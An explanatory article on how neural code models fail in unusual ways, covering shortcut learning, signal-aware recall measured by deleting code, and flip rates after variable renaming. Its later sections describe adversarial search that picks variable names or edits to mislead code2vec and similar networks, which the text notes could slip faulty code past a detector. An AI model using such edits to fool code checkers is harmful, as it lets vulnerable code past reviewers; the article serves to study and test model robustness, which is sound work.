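# Unusual failures of code models and how to test for them before deployment

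## What code models do and what counts as an unusual failure

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a label, a text or more code. Programmers use such models to complete half-typed lines, to summarise functions in English and, increasingly, to decide whether code is sound. That last group of jobs goes by the name of code-quality tasks, and two lines of C are enough to show what they involve:

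```c
char buf[10];
buf[10] = 'x';
```

The first line reserves ten cells of memory, numbered 0 to 9 in C. The second line writes to cell 10, which is outside the reserved space. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes exploit one to take control of a program. Given these two lines, a vulnerability detector should return "faulty", a fault locator should point to the second line, a review model should comment on the index, and a repair model should return a corrected line such as `buf[9] = 'x';`.

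Some models do this sort of work almost perfectly on a test set but give a different answer after an edit that no programmer would think relevant.

### Three generations of models

The earliest code models were small networks that researchers trained from scratch for a single task. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) worked with three common designs, which differ in the form of their input. A convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition, receives the code as a grid of numbers, as it would a photograph. A recurrent network reads the program's tokens (its words, numbers and symbols) in order and keeps a running memory of them. A graph network receives a web of nodes and edges that records the program's grammar, the order of its steps and how data moves between them. All three label the code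 healthy or buggy.

Other small networks return more detailed output. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) studies networks that predict a Java method's name from its body, and others that look for "variable misuse", a place where the programmer used the wrong variable. The variable-misuse networks return two positions, one for the wrong variable and one for a place where the right variable occurs.

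Pre-trained encoders came next. Engineers first train a larger network on a great deal of unlabelled code, typically by hiding some tokens and having the network fill them in. They then train it further on a smaller labelled set for a specific task. CodeBERT, a well-known example, accepts up to 512 tokens, roughly a function or two. By 2022, when Xu and Zhu published *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence*, pre-trained models dominated research on code. Researchers have applied them to vulnerability detection, code review and program repair, among other tasks.

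The third generation consists of general language models, which engineers train on prose as well as code. The input is now a written request together with the code, and it can be as loose as "can this pointer be null here?" or "does this change fix the bug?". The output is text: a verdict, an explanation, a patch. A language model can also work as an agent inside a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A repair agent might begin with two commands like these, the first to find every use of an array and the second to run the project's tests:

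```
grep -n "buf\[" src/*.c
make test
```

*Position: Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* (2025) compares AI coding systems to compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into machine code, because both translate a higher-level description into a lower-level one. The comparison fails in one useful respect, which is that a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of what it translates, while a language model comes with no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that when a model translates a C program to Python, infinitely many Python programs would behave identically to the original on all valid inputs, but the model may produce none of them.

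A small first-generation network, once trained as a detector, normally returns the same label every time it receives the same function. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can call the same two lines of C faulty in one run and fine in the next. Anyone who wants to attribute a changed answer to an edit has to rule out this run-to-run variation first.

### How to read a test score

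Most of the numbers in this field come from a table like the following made-up example. A detector examined 100 functions, 20 of which are actually faulty.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of faulty functions that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are faulty, here 18 of 30, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.72, which papers often write as 72. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all functions that the detector classifies correctly, is 86% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 80%.

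None of these figures depends on *why* the detector flagged a function. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues proposed signal-aware recall to fill that gap. For each of the 18 faulty functions the detector caught, a program deletes code piece by piece for as long as the detector keeps flagging what remains. Suppose the original fault survives in 11 of the 18 reduced functions. In the other seven, the detector still flagged code that no longer contained the fault. Signal-aware recall counts only the 11, so it is 11 of 20, or 55%, compared with an ordinary recall of 90%.

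### Edits, shortcuts and pairs

To find out what an answer depends on, researchers change the code and watch the answer. It matters a good deal which kind of change they make. A meaning-preserving change leaves the program's observable behaviour the same on every input. Renaming a local variable is the standard example:

```c
char name[10];
name[10] = 'x';
```

This version has the same overflow as the first, so a detector that flagged the first should flag this one. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the answer changes after an edit that should not change it. If a tester renames variables in 100 functions and seven answers change, the flip rate is 7%.

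A label-preserving change is looser. It may alter what the program does, so long as the correct answer to the task stays put. Take these two lines from a larger function, in which `buf` still has ten cells:

```c
buf[10] = 'x';
puts("saved");
```

Deleting the second line changes what the program prints but doesn't affect the overflow in the first. The distinction between meaning-preserving and label-preserving changes affects what a test can show. There is a strong argument that the answer should stay the same after a meaning-preserving change, whatever the task, but after a label-preserving change someone has to check that the label is still correct for the particular task.

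Some programs differ in kind from those in the model's training data, by project, period, language or rules. These are out-of-distribution programs. For a detector that has only ever met C, two lines of Python would qualify:

```python
buf = [0] * 10
buf[10] = 1
```

They look like the C example, but Python stops with an error where C may write into neighbouring memory. A detector that treats the two alike is applying a C rule that does not hold in Python.

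The idea that ties most of these tests together is the shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Imagine a training set with this pattern in it:

```c
char buf[10];   /* every faulty sample calls its array buf */
char arr[10];   /* every sound sample calls its array arr */
```

A network could sort this collection perfectly by the name alone, and nothing in ordinary training would discourage it. *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of optimisation. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the error is low, and many different settings can reach a similarly low error. Some may rely on the overflow, and others on the names, the length of the samples, or how often loops occur. A test set from the same collection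 has the same pattern, so the score would not distinguish between these settings.

Models outside coding also learn shortcuts. Scientific American reports that a neural network Dean Pomerleau was training to steer a vehicle went wrong at a bridge. After extensive testing, he found that the network had been using the roadside grass to determine the road's direction, and this method failed at the bridge.

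Real cases in code can be less clear-cut than the definition. Rabin and colleagues removed the name of an Android method, `onCreate`, and a network called Code2Vec correctly predicted it from the body. They then trimmed the method while keeping the prediction unchanged, until almost nothing remained except a call to another method named `onCreate`. They call this a short-cut. Yet the original body contained `super.onCreate`, a call to the parent class's version, which they say a developer would take as strong evidence for the name. The network's behaviour is suspect because the prediction stayed the same after `super` had been cut to a meaningless `s`. The prediction therefore did not depend on the call being to the parent class, which is what makes the clue a fair one.

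One more term follows from all this. A paired test compares a model's answers on two versions of the same program, which are either equivalent to each other or, as here, a fault and its fix:

```c
buf[10] = 'x';   /* fault */
buf[9] = 'x';    /* fix */
```

A detector that relied on the name `buf` would flag both lines. A test set with no such pairs might never reveal this flaw.

### What separates an unusual failure from an ordinary error

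All code models make mistakes, and most of the mistakes are unremarkable. A detector that receives one function at a time will miss faults that depend on a second function, which lowers its recall on test sets that contain them. Some wrong answers can hardly be blamed on the model, because the code alone doesn't determine the right one. Trail of Bits discusses a C addition that may overflow, where an exact translation depends on what the original developer expected the compiler to do.

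Suneja, Zheng and colleagues tested a graph network with an F1 of 99 on a short C function that writes to cell 93 of an array with 55 cells. The network correctly labelled the function buggy. The researchers then added the line `a = 43;` after the faulty write, where it could not affect anything, and the label changed to non-buggy. In a second function, they shortened the condition `b < a` to `b`, and the label changed again, even though both conditions are true for the values in that program and lead to the same overflow.

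These failures differ from ordinary ones in three ways. They were not apparent from the test score, which was nearly perfect. The edits look irrelevant to anyone who knows C. And nobody can inspect the network and find the rule that changed the answer. "Unusual" here refers to the kind of failure, not how often it occurs.

Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, and even a model with an F1 of 99 makes some mistakes. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues say the flips only made them suspicious and led them to run a larger experiment on what their detectors relied on. Researchers at MIT and IBM did measure a failure rate. According to MIT News' *Toward deep learning models that can reason about code like humans*, a model that summarises programs failed a third of the time after a single edit and more than half of the time after five. But an algorithm chose those edits for the damage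 they would do, so the figures show the effect of the worst edits, and a programmer's everyday renaming would presumably do less harm.

### Errors that developers can trace

The traditional tools for this work make plenty of mistakes too. A static analyser examines code without running it, either by reasoning about the ways in which the program could execute or by matching rules for particular defects. Its known weakness is the false alarm. Suppose an analyser meets these lines and cannot see inside the function `ready`:

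```c
if (ready(p))
    p[0] = 'x';
```

It may warn that `p` could be null (point to nothing), even if `ready` checks for exactly that. The warning is wrong, but a developer can work out that the analyser applied its rule about null pointers without taking the check inside `ready` into account. The developer can dismiss the warning or move the check, and can predict that the analyser will repeat the mistake in similar code. Dynamic analysis, which runs the program and records what happens, has a limit that is just as easy to explain, since it misses faults on paths that it never executes.

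A code model offers no comparable trail. It is a black box, meaning that people can see its answers but not how it reached them. IBM's *What is black box AI?* explains that even when a model is open, its users cannot interpret what happens in the layers between input and output. A language model will explain its answer on request, but the same network generates that explanation, which may not describe how the model reached the answer.

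*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) notes that a developer who does not understand why a model flagged some code may dismiss a real vulnerability, or may believe the warning but not know what to fix. With a static analyser, developers can inspect the rules behind a warning, although large analysers are complicated and busy teams often silence warnings without tracing them.

### The call for verification in 2021

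The IBM group brought these concerns together in *Towards Reliable AI for Source Code Understanding*, a short paper for the ACM Symposium on Cloud Computing in November 2021 (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). They argued that the quality of open-source software matters to everyone because the cloud industry depends on it. They also noted that the abundance of open code had made it easy to train models, which were becoming popular for code analysis. But the group had observed "certain peculiarities with these black-boxes", and asked that people verify the models' reliability before using them to offset traditional code analysis.

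The paper sorts reliability problems into three stages: data collection, model training and prediction analysis. The concerns that Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues list in their paper of the same month illustrate these problems. Duplicated samples and unreliable labels arise during data collection, and a model picks up shortcuts during training. Prediction analysis examines whether an answer is based on the fault in the code or on something else.

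For each stage, the position paper also describes advantages particular to source code. Unlike a photograph, a program can be compiled, so a researcher can shorten it, confirm that it is still valid and use a separate tool to check whether the bug is still there. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues use that property in training. They add shortened programs with known labels to the data, hoping that the network will learn fewer shortcuts when there is less irrelevant code.

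The position paper calls on researchers to work together to secure "credibility, accountability, and traceability" for AI models of code, but the evidence for its position has to come from experiments. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, when most code models were networks with one task. Its condition that a model be checked before it takes over work from the analyser still applies to any code model.

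## A buffer-overflow detector that did not need the overflow

Suneja and colleagues released their study of vulnerability detectors in 2020 and presented it at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference, in 2021. The detectors are small networks and long out of date, but the programs are so short that a reader can check the argument by hand. The study began with the graph network that had an F1 of 99 and changed its verdict after two small edits. This is the function in which the researchers shortened a condition:

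```c
int a = 99;
int b = 57;
char arr[69];
if (b < a) {
    b = 78;
}
arr[b] = 'X';
```

The original program checks `if (b < a)` when `b` is 57 and `a` is 99, so it sets `b` to 78 and then writes to cell 78 of an array whose last cell is number 68. The edited version checks `if (b)` instead. C treats any nonzero number as true, so this version also sets `b` to 78 and makes the same out-of-bounds write. The network labelled the original buggy and the edited version non-buggy. The condition does matter in this function, because the write would be safe if `b` stayed at 57, but a detector that worked out whether the branch runs would have flagged both versions.

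The other edit added the line `a = 43;` after the program had already written to a 55-cell array at index `a`, which was 93 at the time. An index of 43 would have been safe, so perhaps the network responded to the value but not to when it was assigned, though a single flip isn't enough to confirm that.

These flips prompted a larger experiment that uses a method called prediction-preserving input minimisation. The method only deletes code, so it does not make edits like the added assignment.

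### Deleting code for as long as the verdict holds

The deletions follow a procedure called delta debugging, which its inventors first used on crash reports for the Mozilla browser. Such a report might include a long web page, most of which had nothing to do with the crash. Delta debugging finds a small part that still causes it:

1. Split the page into two pieces, and test each piece alone.
2. If one piece still crashes the browser, discard the rest and start again with that piece.
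3. Otherwise, test what remains of the page after removing each piece in turn. If the browser still crashes, leave that piece out for good and carry on.
4. If none of this works, split the page into twice as many pieces and repeat.
5. Stop when the pieces are single elements and removing any one of them prevents the crash.

The result is called 1-minimal, because no single element can go. In the best case the procedure is as quick as a binary search.

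To test a detector, Suneja and colleagues replaced the web page with a C or C++ function, divided into tokens, and the crash with the verdict "buggy". They started with faulty functions from the test set that the detector had flagged. A deletion counted as successful only if the shortened function compiled and the detector still flagged it. A bug checker also had to find either the original bug, of the same type and in the same place, or no bug. This last rule was needed because a deletion might create a new fault, which the detector would be right to flag.

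One of their examples is a function with a pointless statement in the middle:

```c
void foo(int a) {
    int b = 10;
    int buf[10];
    a + 3;
    buf[b] = 1;
}
```

Cutting this function into halves or quarters produces only fragments that do not compile. With eight pieces, the 13th attempt removes `a + 3;` and leaves a valid program that the detector still flags. Attempts 15, 34 and 46 also succeed in removing code, and after that nothing more can be removed. The final version still contains the overflow, so under this method the function counts in the detector's favour.

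For the final check, the researchers mainly used Infer, a static analyser from Facebook, to determine whether the 1-minimal program still had the original bug. If it did not, the detector had labelled a program buggy even though the original bug was gone. For functions from real projects, the whole procedure took about two minutes on average and almost 15 minutes at worst.

### A copying loop that no longer copies

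The other example comes from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of artificial programs for testing static analysers. The central part of the function reads as follows:

```cpp
wchar_t * data = NULL;
data = new wchar_t[10];
{
    wchar_t source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;
    size_t i, sourceLen;
    sourceLen = wcslen(source);
    for (i = 0; i < sourceLen + 1; i++)
    {
        data[i] = source[i];
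    }
```

The buffer `data` has room for 10 characters and `source` has room for 11. The loop copies one into the other, character by character, and can write past the end of `data`. A convolutional network with an F1 of 97 correctly labelled the function buggy. Minimisation reduced this part to the following:

```cpp
wchar_t * data = NULL;
data = new wchar_t[10];
{
    wchar_t source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;
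    size_t i = wcslen(source);
    for (;;)
    {
    }
```

The program no longer contains the copy statement in which the overflow occurred, but the network still returned "buggy". Two buffers of unequal size and a loop, or some part of that, were enough to produce this output.

The reduced program contains an endless loop, which is itself a defect and which the check for new bugs evidently missed. Juliet covers many types of vulnerability and the network returns only "buggy" or "healthy", so one could defend the "buggy" verdict. But the network can't have found the overflow in the reduced program, because that program doesn't contain one.

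### From single cases to signal-aware recall

To turn such cases into a measurement, Suneja and colleagues divide the faulty functions in a test set into three groups. FN, for false negatives, is the number that the detector missed. TP′ is the number it flagged whose 1-minimal version still contains the original bug, and FN′ is the number it flagged whose 1-minimal version does not. In these terms, ordinary and signal-aware recall are:

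recall = (TP′ + FN′) / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

On the s-bAbI collection, the graph network had a recall of 99.7% and a signal-aware recall of 62.7%. At these rates, it would flag 997 of 1,000 faulty functions. After minimisation, 627 of those would keep the overflow, and the other 370 would lose it but still be labelled "buggy". The researchers expect the two values to match for a detector that has learned what an overflow is, and they do not regard the gap as a flaw in recall as a metric.

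They trained the three architectures, convolutional, recurrent and graph, separately on each of three datasets. The values are percentages:

| Code | Network | Accuracy | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 97.5 | 95.4 | 58.4 |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 97.6 | 95.9 | 59.6 |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.6 | 99.7 | 62.7 |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 97.9 | 99.9 | 77.0 |
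| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.0 | 98.6 | 76.0 |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.6 | 99.9 | 76.8 |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 60.0 | 54.9 | 46.2 |
| GitHub | Recurrent | 57.1 | 61.8 | 52.4 |
| GitHub | Graph | 59.3 | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The gap between the two kinds of recall is about 37 points on s-bAbI, 23 on Juliet and 9 on GitHub. The parts of the code that the detectors relied on partly explain these differences.

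*Towards security defect prediction with AI* (Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos, 2018) describes the generator that produces the s-bAbI programs. Each program is a single `main` function with up to ten variables, named `entity_0`, `entity_1` and so on, and whole numbers from 0 to 99. The programs contain branches, loops and random values but no calls to user-defined functions. Suneja and colleagues generated almost 475,000 of them, half faulty and half sound. Such a simple generator may well leave regularities that a network can use in place of the overflow. Sestili and colleagues had already recognized this risk when they trained a different kind of network on such programs, and wrote that they would not expect it to find overflows in code the generator had not produced.

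Some of the Juliet detectors' higher signal-aware recall may be an artefact. The convolutional network correctly flagged 3,775 faulty Juliet functions, but the procedure could not shorten 534 of them, in 476 cases because a Windows header would not compile on the researchers' Linux machines. The formula counts these 534 functions in the detector's favour because they still contain their bugs. Among the functions that were shortened, the share that kept the bug would be about 73%.

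The GitHub data consists of 6,728 functions from five open-source projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The small gap here is not reassuring, because the detectors classified only 57 to 60% of the functions correctly and so had far less apparent skill to lose. Suneja and colleagues think real code is more varied and has fewer artificial regularities, which would explain both the smaller gap and the poor accuracy. That seems plausible, although datasets from real projects contain shortcuts too.

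### Three architectures, nearly the same functions

The three networks also agreed to a surprising degree on which functions kept their bug. Their sets of such functions overlapped by 91% on s-bAbI, 96.9% on Juliet and 49.3% on GitHub. The overlap for all correctly flagged functions was similarly high on the artificial data, but networks that catch nearly everything will almost inevitably catch the same things. The agreement on functions that kept their bug is more informative, because three unrelated selections of about 60% each would have only about 22% of all functions in common.

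Suneja and colleagues had not expected this from such different designs. They concluded that all three networks had learned the same peculiarities of the data. These peculiarities were probably in the structure of the programs. They are unlikely to have been in the variable names, because the researchers replaced names with stock tokens such as `Var` before training the convolutional and recurrent networks.

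But the overlap may partly reflect the test itself, because all three networks went through the same deletion procedure, with the same compiler and bug checker. If the networks tolerated most deletions, the procedure would have removed much the same code each time, and the bug would have survived or disappeared in the same functions. The average reductions on s-bAbI are consistent with this, as they are almost identical at 41.0, 42.7 and 41.9% of tokens.

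### How much the reduced programs prove

The main doubt about the method is that the reduced programs may be unlike anything in the training data. Suneja and colleagues insist on compilable code because they think it unfair to "abuse the model by throwing random code at it". That rules out the worst cases, but code that compiles can still look like nothing a programmer would write, as the empty `for (;;)` loop shows. The detector must choose one of two labels even for very odd input. If it tends to choose "buggy" in such cases, the procedure will keep deleting code until the bug is gone, even if the detector relied on the overflow to classify the full function. The experiment reduced only faulty functions that the detector had caught, so it does not show how often the detector flags sound code that has been reduced in the same way.

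In a follow-up paper, Suneja and colleagues added reduced programs to a graph network's training data, which raised its signal-aware recall on s-bAbI to almost 96% of its recall. Adding ordinary samples had no comparable effect. This leaves the objection open, because the network may have learned to look for the overflow, or it may simply have become familiar with reduced programs. The objection weakens the inference from "the detector did not need the overflow here" to "the overflow played no part in the original verdict". It applies much less to the two flips at the start, because those edited functions look quite ordinary.

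The bug checker, Infer, can also be wrong. If it misses an overflow still in the reduced program, the detector loses credit it deserves. Static analysers do miss bugs in code of this kind. When Sestili and colleagues ran four of them, not including Infer, on s-bAbI programs, the tools found between 57 and 87% of the unsafe writes. Suneja and colleagues therefore checked whether the faulty lines were still present whenever Infer disagreed with the known bug, and they counted even a partial match in the detector's favour. They also report that detectors lacked signal awareness when judged by this lenient line check alone.

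This evidence supports the direction of the result more strongly than its size. In the follow-up, Suneja and colleagues dropped the line check, relied on Infer alone, and used only functions where Infer had found the original bug. The values came out lower. Judging by the improvement they report, the graph network's signal-aware recall on s-bAbI started at about 45% of its recall, compared with 63% in the earlier study. On Juliet it appears to have started at little more than a tenth of recall, compared with 77%. The training sets were also smaller, so the checker may not account for the whole difference, but the percentages depend heavily on who or what decides whether a bug is still there. Under both rules, many functions kept their label after losing their bug.

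For the GitHub functions, the check is partly circular. The functions come from *D2A* (2021), an IBM dataset labelled using reports from the static analyser Infer on versions of a project before and after a bug fix. Using Infer to check whether the bug is still there is therefore close to checking whether Infer still gives the same warning, and some of the original warnings may have been false alarms.

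Suneja and colleagues also respond to the checker problem by pointing out that nobody would need a neural detector if a perfect checker existed. However, the test does not require a perfect checker. The checker only has to recognise one known bug in a shortened copy of a program, which is much easier than finding unknown bugs in new code.

Delta debugging stops at a "1-minimal" program, one from which no single token can be removed without changing the detector's verdict. A different sequence of deletions might have led to a smaller program, but finding the smallest would take an exponential number of tests. The researchers argue that this works in the detector's favour, because they give it credit whenever the 1-minimal program contains the bug, even though a still smaller program might have kept the verdict without the bug. They therefore call their measurement an upper bound.

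They are right if the question is whether any bug-free remnant of the function exists that the detector still flags. Finding one answers the question, while finding a remnant that contains the bug does not rule out others, so the true number may be lower than the measured one but not higher. Their argument fails if the question is which part of the code produced the original verdict. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) reduced the same Java method in three ways while a network kept predicting the name `main`. Deleting characters left a call to something named `Main`, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting whole branches of the program's grammar tree left the method's signature. Each remnant was sufficient for the prediction, and none was the single reason for it. A vulnerability detector might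 likewise respond to both the overflow and the shape of the loop, either of which would be enough for it to flag the function.

Chance could also raise a detector's score. The reduced s-bAbI programs kept about 58% of their tokens on average, partly because deleting more would have stopped them from compiling. In some of them the overflow will have survived by chance, whether or not the detector used it. Without a comparison against random deletion, it is hard to say how much of the graph network's 62.7% is due to chance.

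A detector's confidence can change considerably even when its verdict does not. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain, Suneja and colleagues (2023) tracked the detectors' confidence during minimisation on 1,000 s-bAbI programs. Confidence rose or fell by at least 10 percentage points at one or more steps in 46% of the programs for a recurrent network and 55% for a convolutional one, while the verdict stayed the same throughout. The deleted tokens behind these shifts included `if`, `while`, `int` and the semicolon. So some of the deleted code did affect the networks, but not enough to change the label.

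These objections are reasons not to read 62.7% as the share of overflows that the network understood. They do not undermine the basic finding that detectors with nearly perfect scores often still flagged code after the fault was removed, because a false alarm on fault-free code is an error even if the code is odd.

### The few tokens that were enough

Rabin and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time and presented it at the same conference. They too applied delta debugging to neural networks, deleting parts of a program as long as the prediction stayed the same. They looked at how much of the program a network needed, but without a bug checker they could not measure whether it relied on the *right* part. The `onCreate` example, in which a network predicted a Java method's name from a few leftover characters, comes from their work.

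The researchers tested four networks on two tasks, usually with a thousand or more programs that each network had handled correctly. For method names, the reduced program had to remain grammatical. For variable misuse, it did not have to be valid code, but it had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since any of them might be the error or its repair. The researchers could remove an average of 61 to 62% of the tokens they were free to delete for the two method-name networks, Code2Vec and Code2Seq. For variable misuse, the averages were 94% for a recurrent network and 89% for a Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, so these two networks needed hardly anything besides the variables.

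For the naming task, the procedure tried about 350 shortened versions of each method. Only about 37 of them were grammatical, but about nine in ten of those led to the same name as the original. Confidence often stayed high until the last successful deletion, and removing one more token then changed the answer. Across all four networks, the input could be shortened by 62.9% when the prediction was correct and by 64.8% when it was incorrect, so a developer could not judge whether a prediction was right from how few tokens it relied on.

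In one Python function, someone had passed the variable `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`, and had done so before `mtime` had a value. When the function was reduced for the recurrent network, the main thing left was the faulty call. For the Transformer, it was the later line that gives `mtime` its value, which looks out of place after the variable has already been used. A programmer might point to either line as evidence of the bug. Rabin and colleagues accept that such patterns are meaningful and reject the idea that the networks are frauds. They object that the networks' predictions barely depended on whether the rest of the function made sense or was there at all.

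In their 2022 paper, Rabin and colleagues looked for tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for a given method name. When deletions followed the grammar, Code2Seq's tokens for `main` were `void`, `String` and `args`, which is close to what a Java programmer would look for. For `init` the only such token was `void`, which many other Java methods also contain, and for `get` there was none. This search finds a recurring clue where a network depends on one, but for names like `init` and `get` the evidence seems to differ from one program to the next.

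## Method-name predictors that changed their answer when a variable was renamed

The overflow experiments deleted code until the fault was gone. Other researchers changed details such as variable names without changing what the program did. Many of them tested code2vec, the network that could still produce the name `onCreate` from a few leftover characters. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) built it to predict a Java method's name from its body, and trained it on about 14 million methods from GitHub. One use they had in mind was code review, where it could suggest better names for methods whose names don't match what they do.

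### From syntax tree to method name

Before code2vec receives a method, a parser turns the code into a syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are the words and values that the programmer typed, and the nodes above them stand for grammatical constructs such as assignments and loops. A program then takes pairs of leaves and records the path from one to the other, up to the point where their branches meet and down again. The statement `x = 7;` produces this record:

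```
x, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr), 7
```

The middle part describes an assignment with a name on one side and a whole number on the other. The two ends hold the actual name and number. From a collection of such records, code2vec arrives at a method name as follows:

1. For each record, look up three lists of numbers, one for the path and one for each end, in tables learned during training.
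2. Combine the three lists into one shorter list, cᵢ.
3. Give each record a weight, αᵢ = exp(cᵢ · a) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · a), where a is another learned list. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. Add up the lists in proportion to their weights. The result, v = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ, represents the whole method.
5. Compare v with a learned list for each method name in the training data, and return the closest match.

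Renaming a variable affects the first step for every record that has the variable at one end, which may be a large share of the records if the variable occurs several times in a short method. The new name has its own entry in the table, which may be unlike the old name's entry. Because the weights must add up to 1, the new name can also reduce the weight on unchanged records.

Alon and colleagues hid parts of the input from the trained network to measure how much each part contributes. With everything visible, its F1 was 58.4, scored on the words in the name regardless of order, so `linesCount` is as good as `countLines`. With only the ends of the paths visible, F1 fell to 40.6, and with only the paths it fell to 12.3. The ends include keywords, types and the names of called methods, so these figures do not isolate the effect of variable names. The network had also been trained with the ends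 visible, and one trained without them might have made better use of the paths.

### One renamed parameter, then millions of edits

Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, show what can go wrong with a method from Hadoop, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data. The method compares two identifiers, first by application and then, if the applications are the same, by attempt. The researchers renamed its parameter `other` to `var0`, which changed the line for the second comparison like this:

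```java
return this.getAttemptId() - other.getAttemptId();   /* before */
return this.getAttemptId() - var0.getAttemptId();    /* after */
```

Given the original body, code2vec correctly predicted `compareTo`. After a variable was renamed to `var0`, it predicted `getCount`, even though the method still had a variable called `compareAppIds` and still called another method named `compareTo`. The name `var0` is not unusual, since it occurs in the training data and a GitHub search returned more than 75,000 Java classes that use it.

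The researchers then tested six changes that preserve a program's meaning. They renamed a variable to `var0`, `var1` and so on, swapped two independent statements, inserted an unused text variable, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, turned a `switch` into `if` statements, and reversed a true-or-false variable along with everything that depends on it. They trained code2vec, code2seq and GGNN on Java collections of about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million methods. Code2seq processes each path node by node and builds the name word by word, while GGNN is a graph network.

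By making one edit in one place at a time, they produced 2.8 million edited methods. The table gives the flip rates in percent, averaged over the three collections:

| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Swap two statements | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Insert an unused variable | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Exchange loop types | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
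| Turn `switch` into `if` | 38.4 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| Reverse a true-or-false variable | 49.2 | 49.0 | 32.5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each edit applies only to some methods. Most methods have a variable to rename but few contain a `switch`, and code2vec and code2seq changed their answers more often on longer methods. For code2vec, the flip rate for renaming fell from 55% with the smallest training set to 42% with the largest. The graph network did not improve with more training data.

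Most of the answers in that 42% were already wrong before the renaming. Out of every 100 renamed methods in the largest collection, code2vec had named about 19 correctly before the change, and about 3 of those then received a wrong name. Another 37 went from one wrong name to another, and one or two went from wrong to right. Correct answers became wrong about 17% of the time for code2vec, 24% for code2seq and 5% for the graph network. Many of the other changes probably occurred where the network had no strong candidate.

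### Names chosen to do damage

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) used an algorithm to pick variable names that would fool the network, whereas `var0` had not been picked for that purpose. The algorithm uses the network's internal values to estimate which replacement name would push the output furthest from the correct answer, tries that name, and repeats this a few times. It requires access to the network or a similar one.

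In one example, code2vec named a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After the algorithm renamed `array` to `ttypes`, code2vec predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When the algorithm instead kept the existing names and added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, code2vec predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%. The network was more confident in both wrong answers than in the correct one, so its confidence would not have warned a user about the errors.

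The researchers tested only methods that code2vec had named correctly. Renaming one variable made the model predict a wrong name for 94% of them, and adding one unused variable did so for 78%. Making it predict a particular wrong name was harder. The paper's headline figure of 89% applies to the target `mergeFrom`, while the success rates for the other nine targets ranged from 17% to 52%.

Two graph networks, GGNN and the newer GNN-FiLM, were harder to mislead than code2vec. They had to fill a gap in a C# program with the right variable, and the algorithm could rename only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer it was targeting. It succeeded 42% of the time against GGNN and 16% against GNN-FiLM. In one case, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in one method led GGNN to choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType` in another method. Both variables have the same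 type, so the program would still compile with the wrong one. The graph networks had at most five variables to choose from, whereas code2vec had about 200,000 method names, so the task may explain as much of the difference as the design.

Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, used an algorithm that chose both where to edit a program and what text to put there. They tested a network that predicts a function's name word by word. The algorithm could make edits such as renaming things, inserting a print statement or adding code that has no effect. The test used 2,800 Python functions that the network had named perfectly. After one edit, 30.25% of the words in its answers were wrong, and after five edits, 51.68% were. For 2,300 Java functions, the figures were 29.08% and 40.53%.

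Martineau (2021), in *Toward deep-learning models that can reason about code more like humans*, reported the Python results as the failure rates mentioned earlier, a third and more than half. But the paper counts words, not programs. A three-word name with one wrong word counts as one failure and two successes, so the share of functions with a faulty name was probably higher. The tested functions also may not be typical, because they were the ones the network had named perfectly, and its F1 on the full test data was only about 34.

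### Everyday harm and worst cases

When a tester samples edits at random from those programmers actually make, the flip rate estimates how often ordinary edits change the model's answer. Using an algorithm to search for the most damaging edit instead shows how badly the model can fail. That matters when someone wants to slip faulty code past a detector, but it doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in normal use.

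On methods that code2vec had named correctly, changing a variable's name to a fixed replacement such as `var0` led to a wrong method name about 17% of the time, compared with 94% for variable names found by search. Yefet and colleagues also tried random variable names, which led to a wrong method name for 66% of the methods. That rate is high for random names because the test was itself a simple search, in which each method got as many tries as the algorithm had and one wrong answer was enough. If a single random name had a one-in-six chance of changing the answer, six independent tries would succeed for 1 − (5/6)⁶ = 67% of methods.

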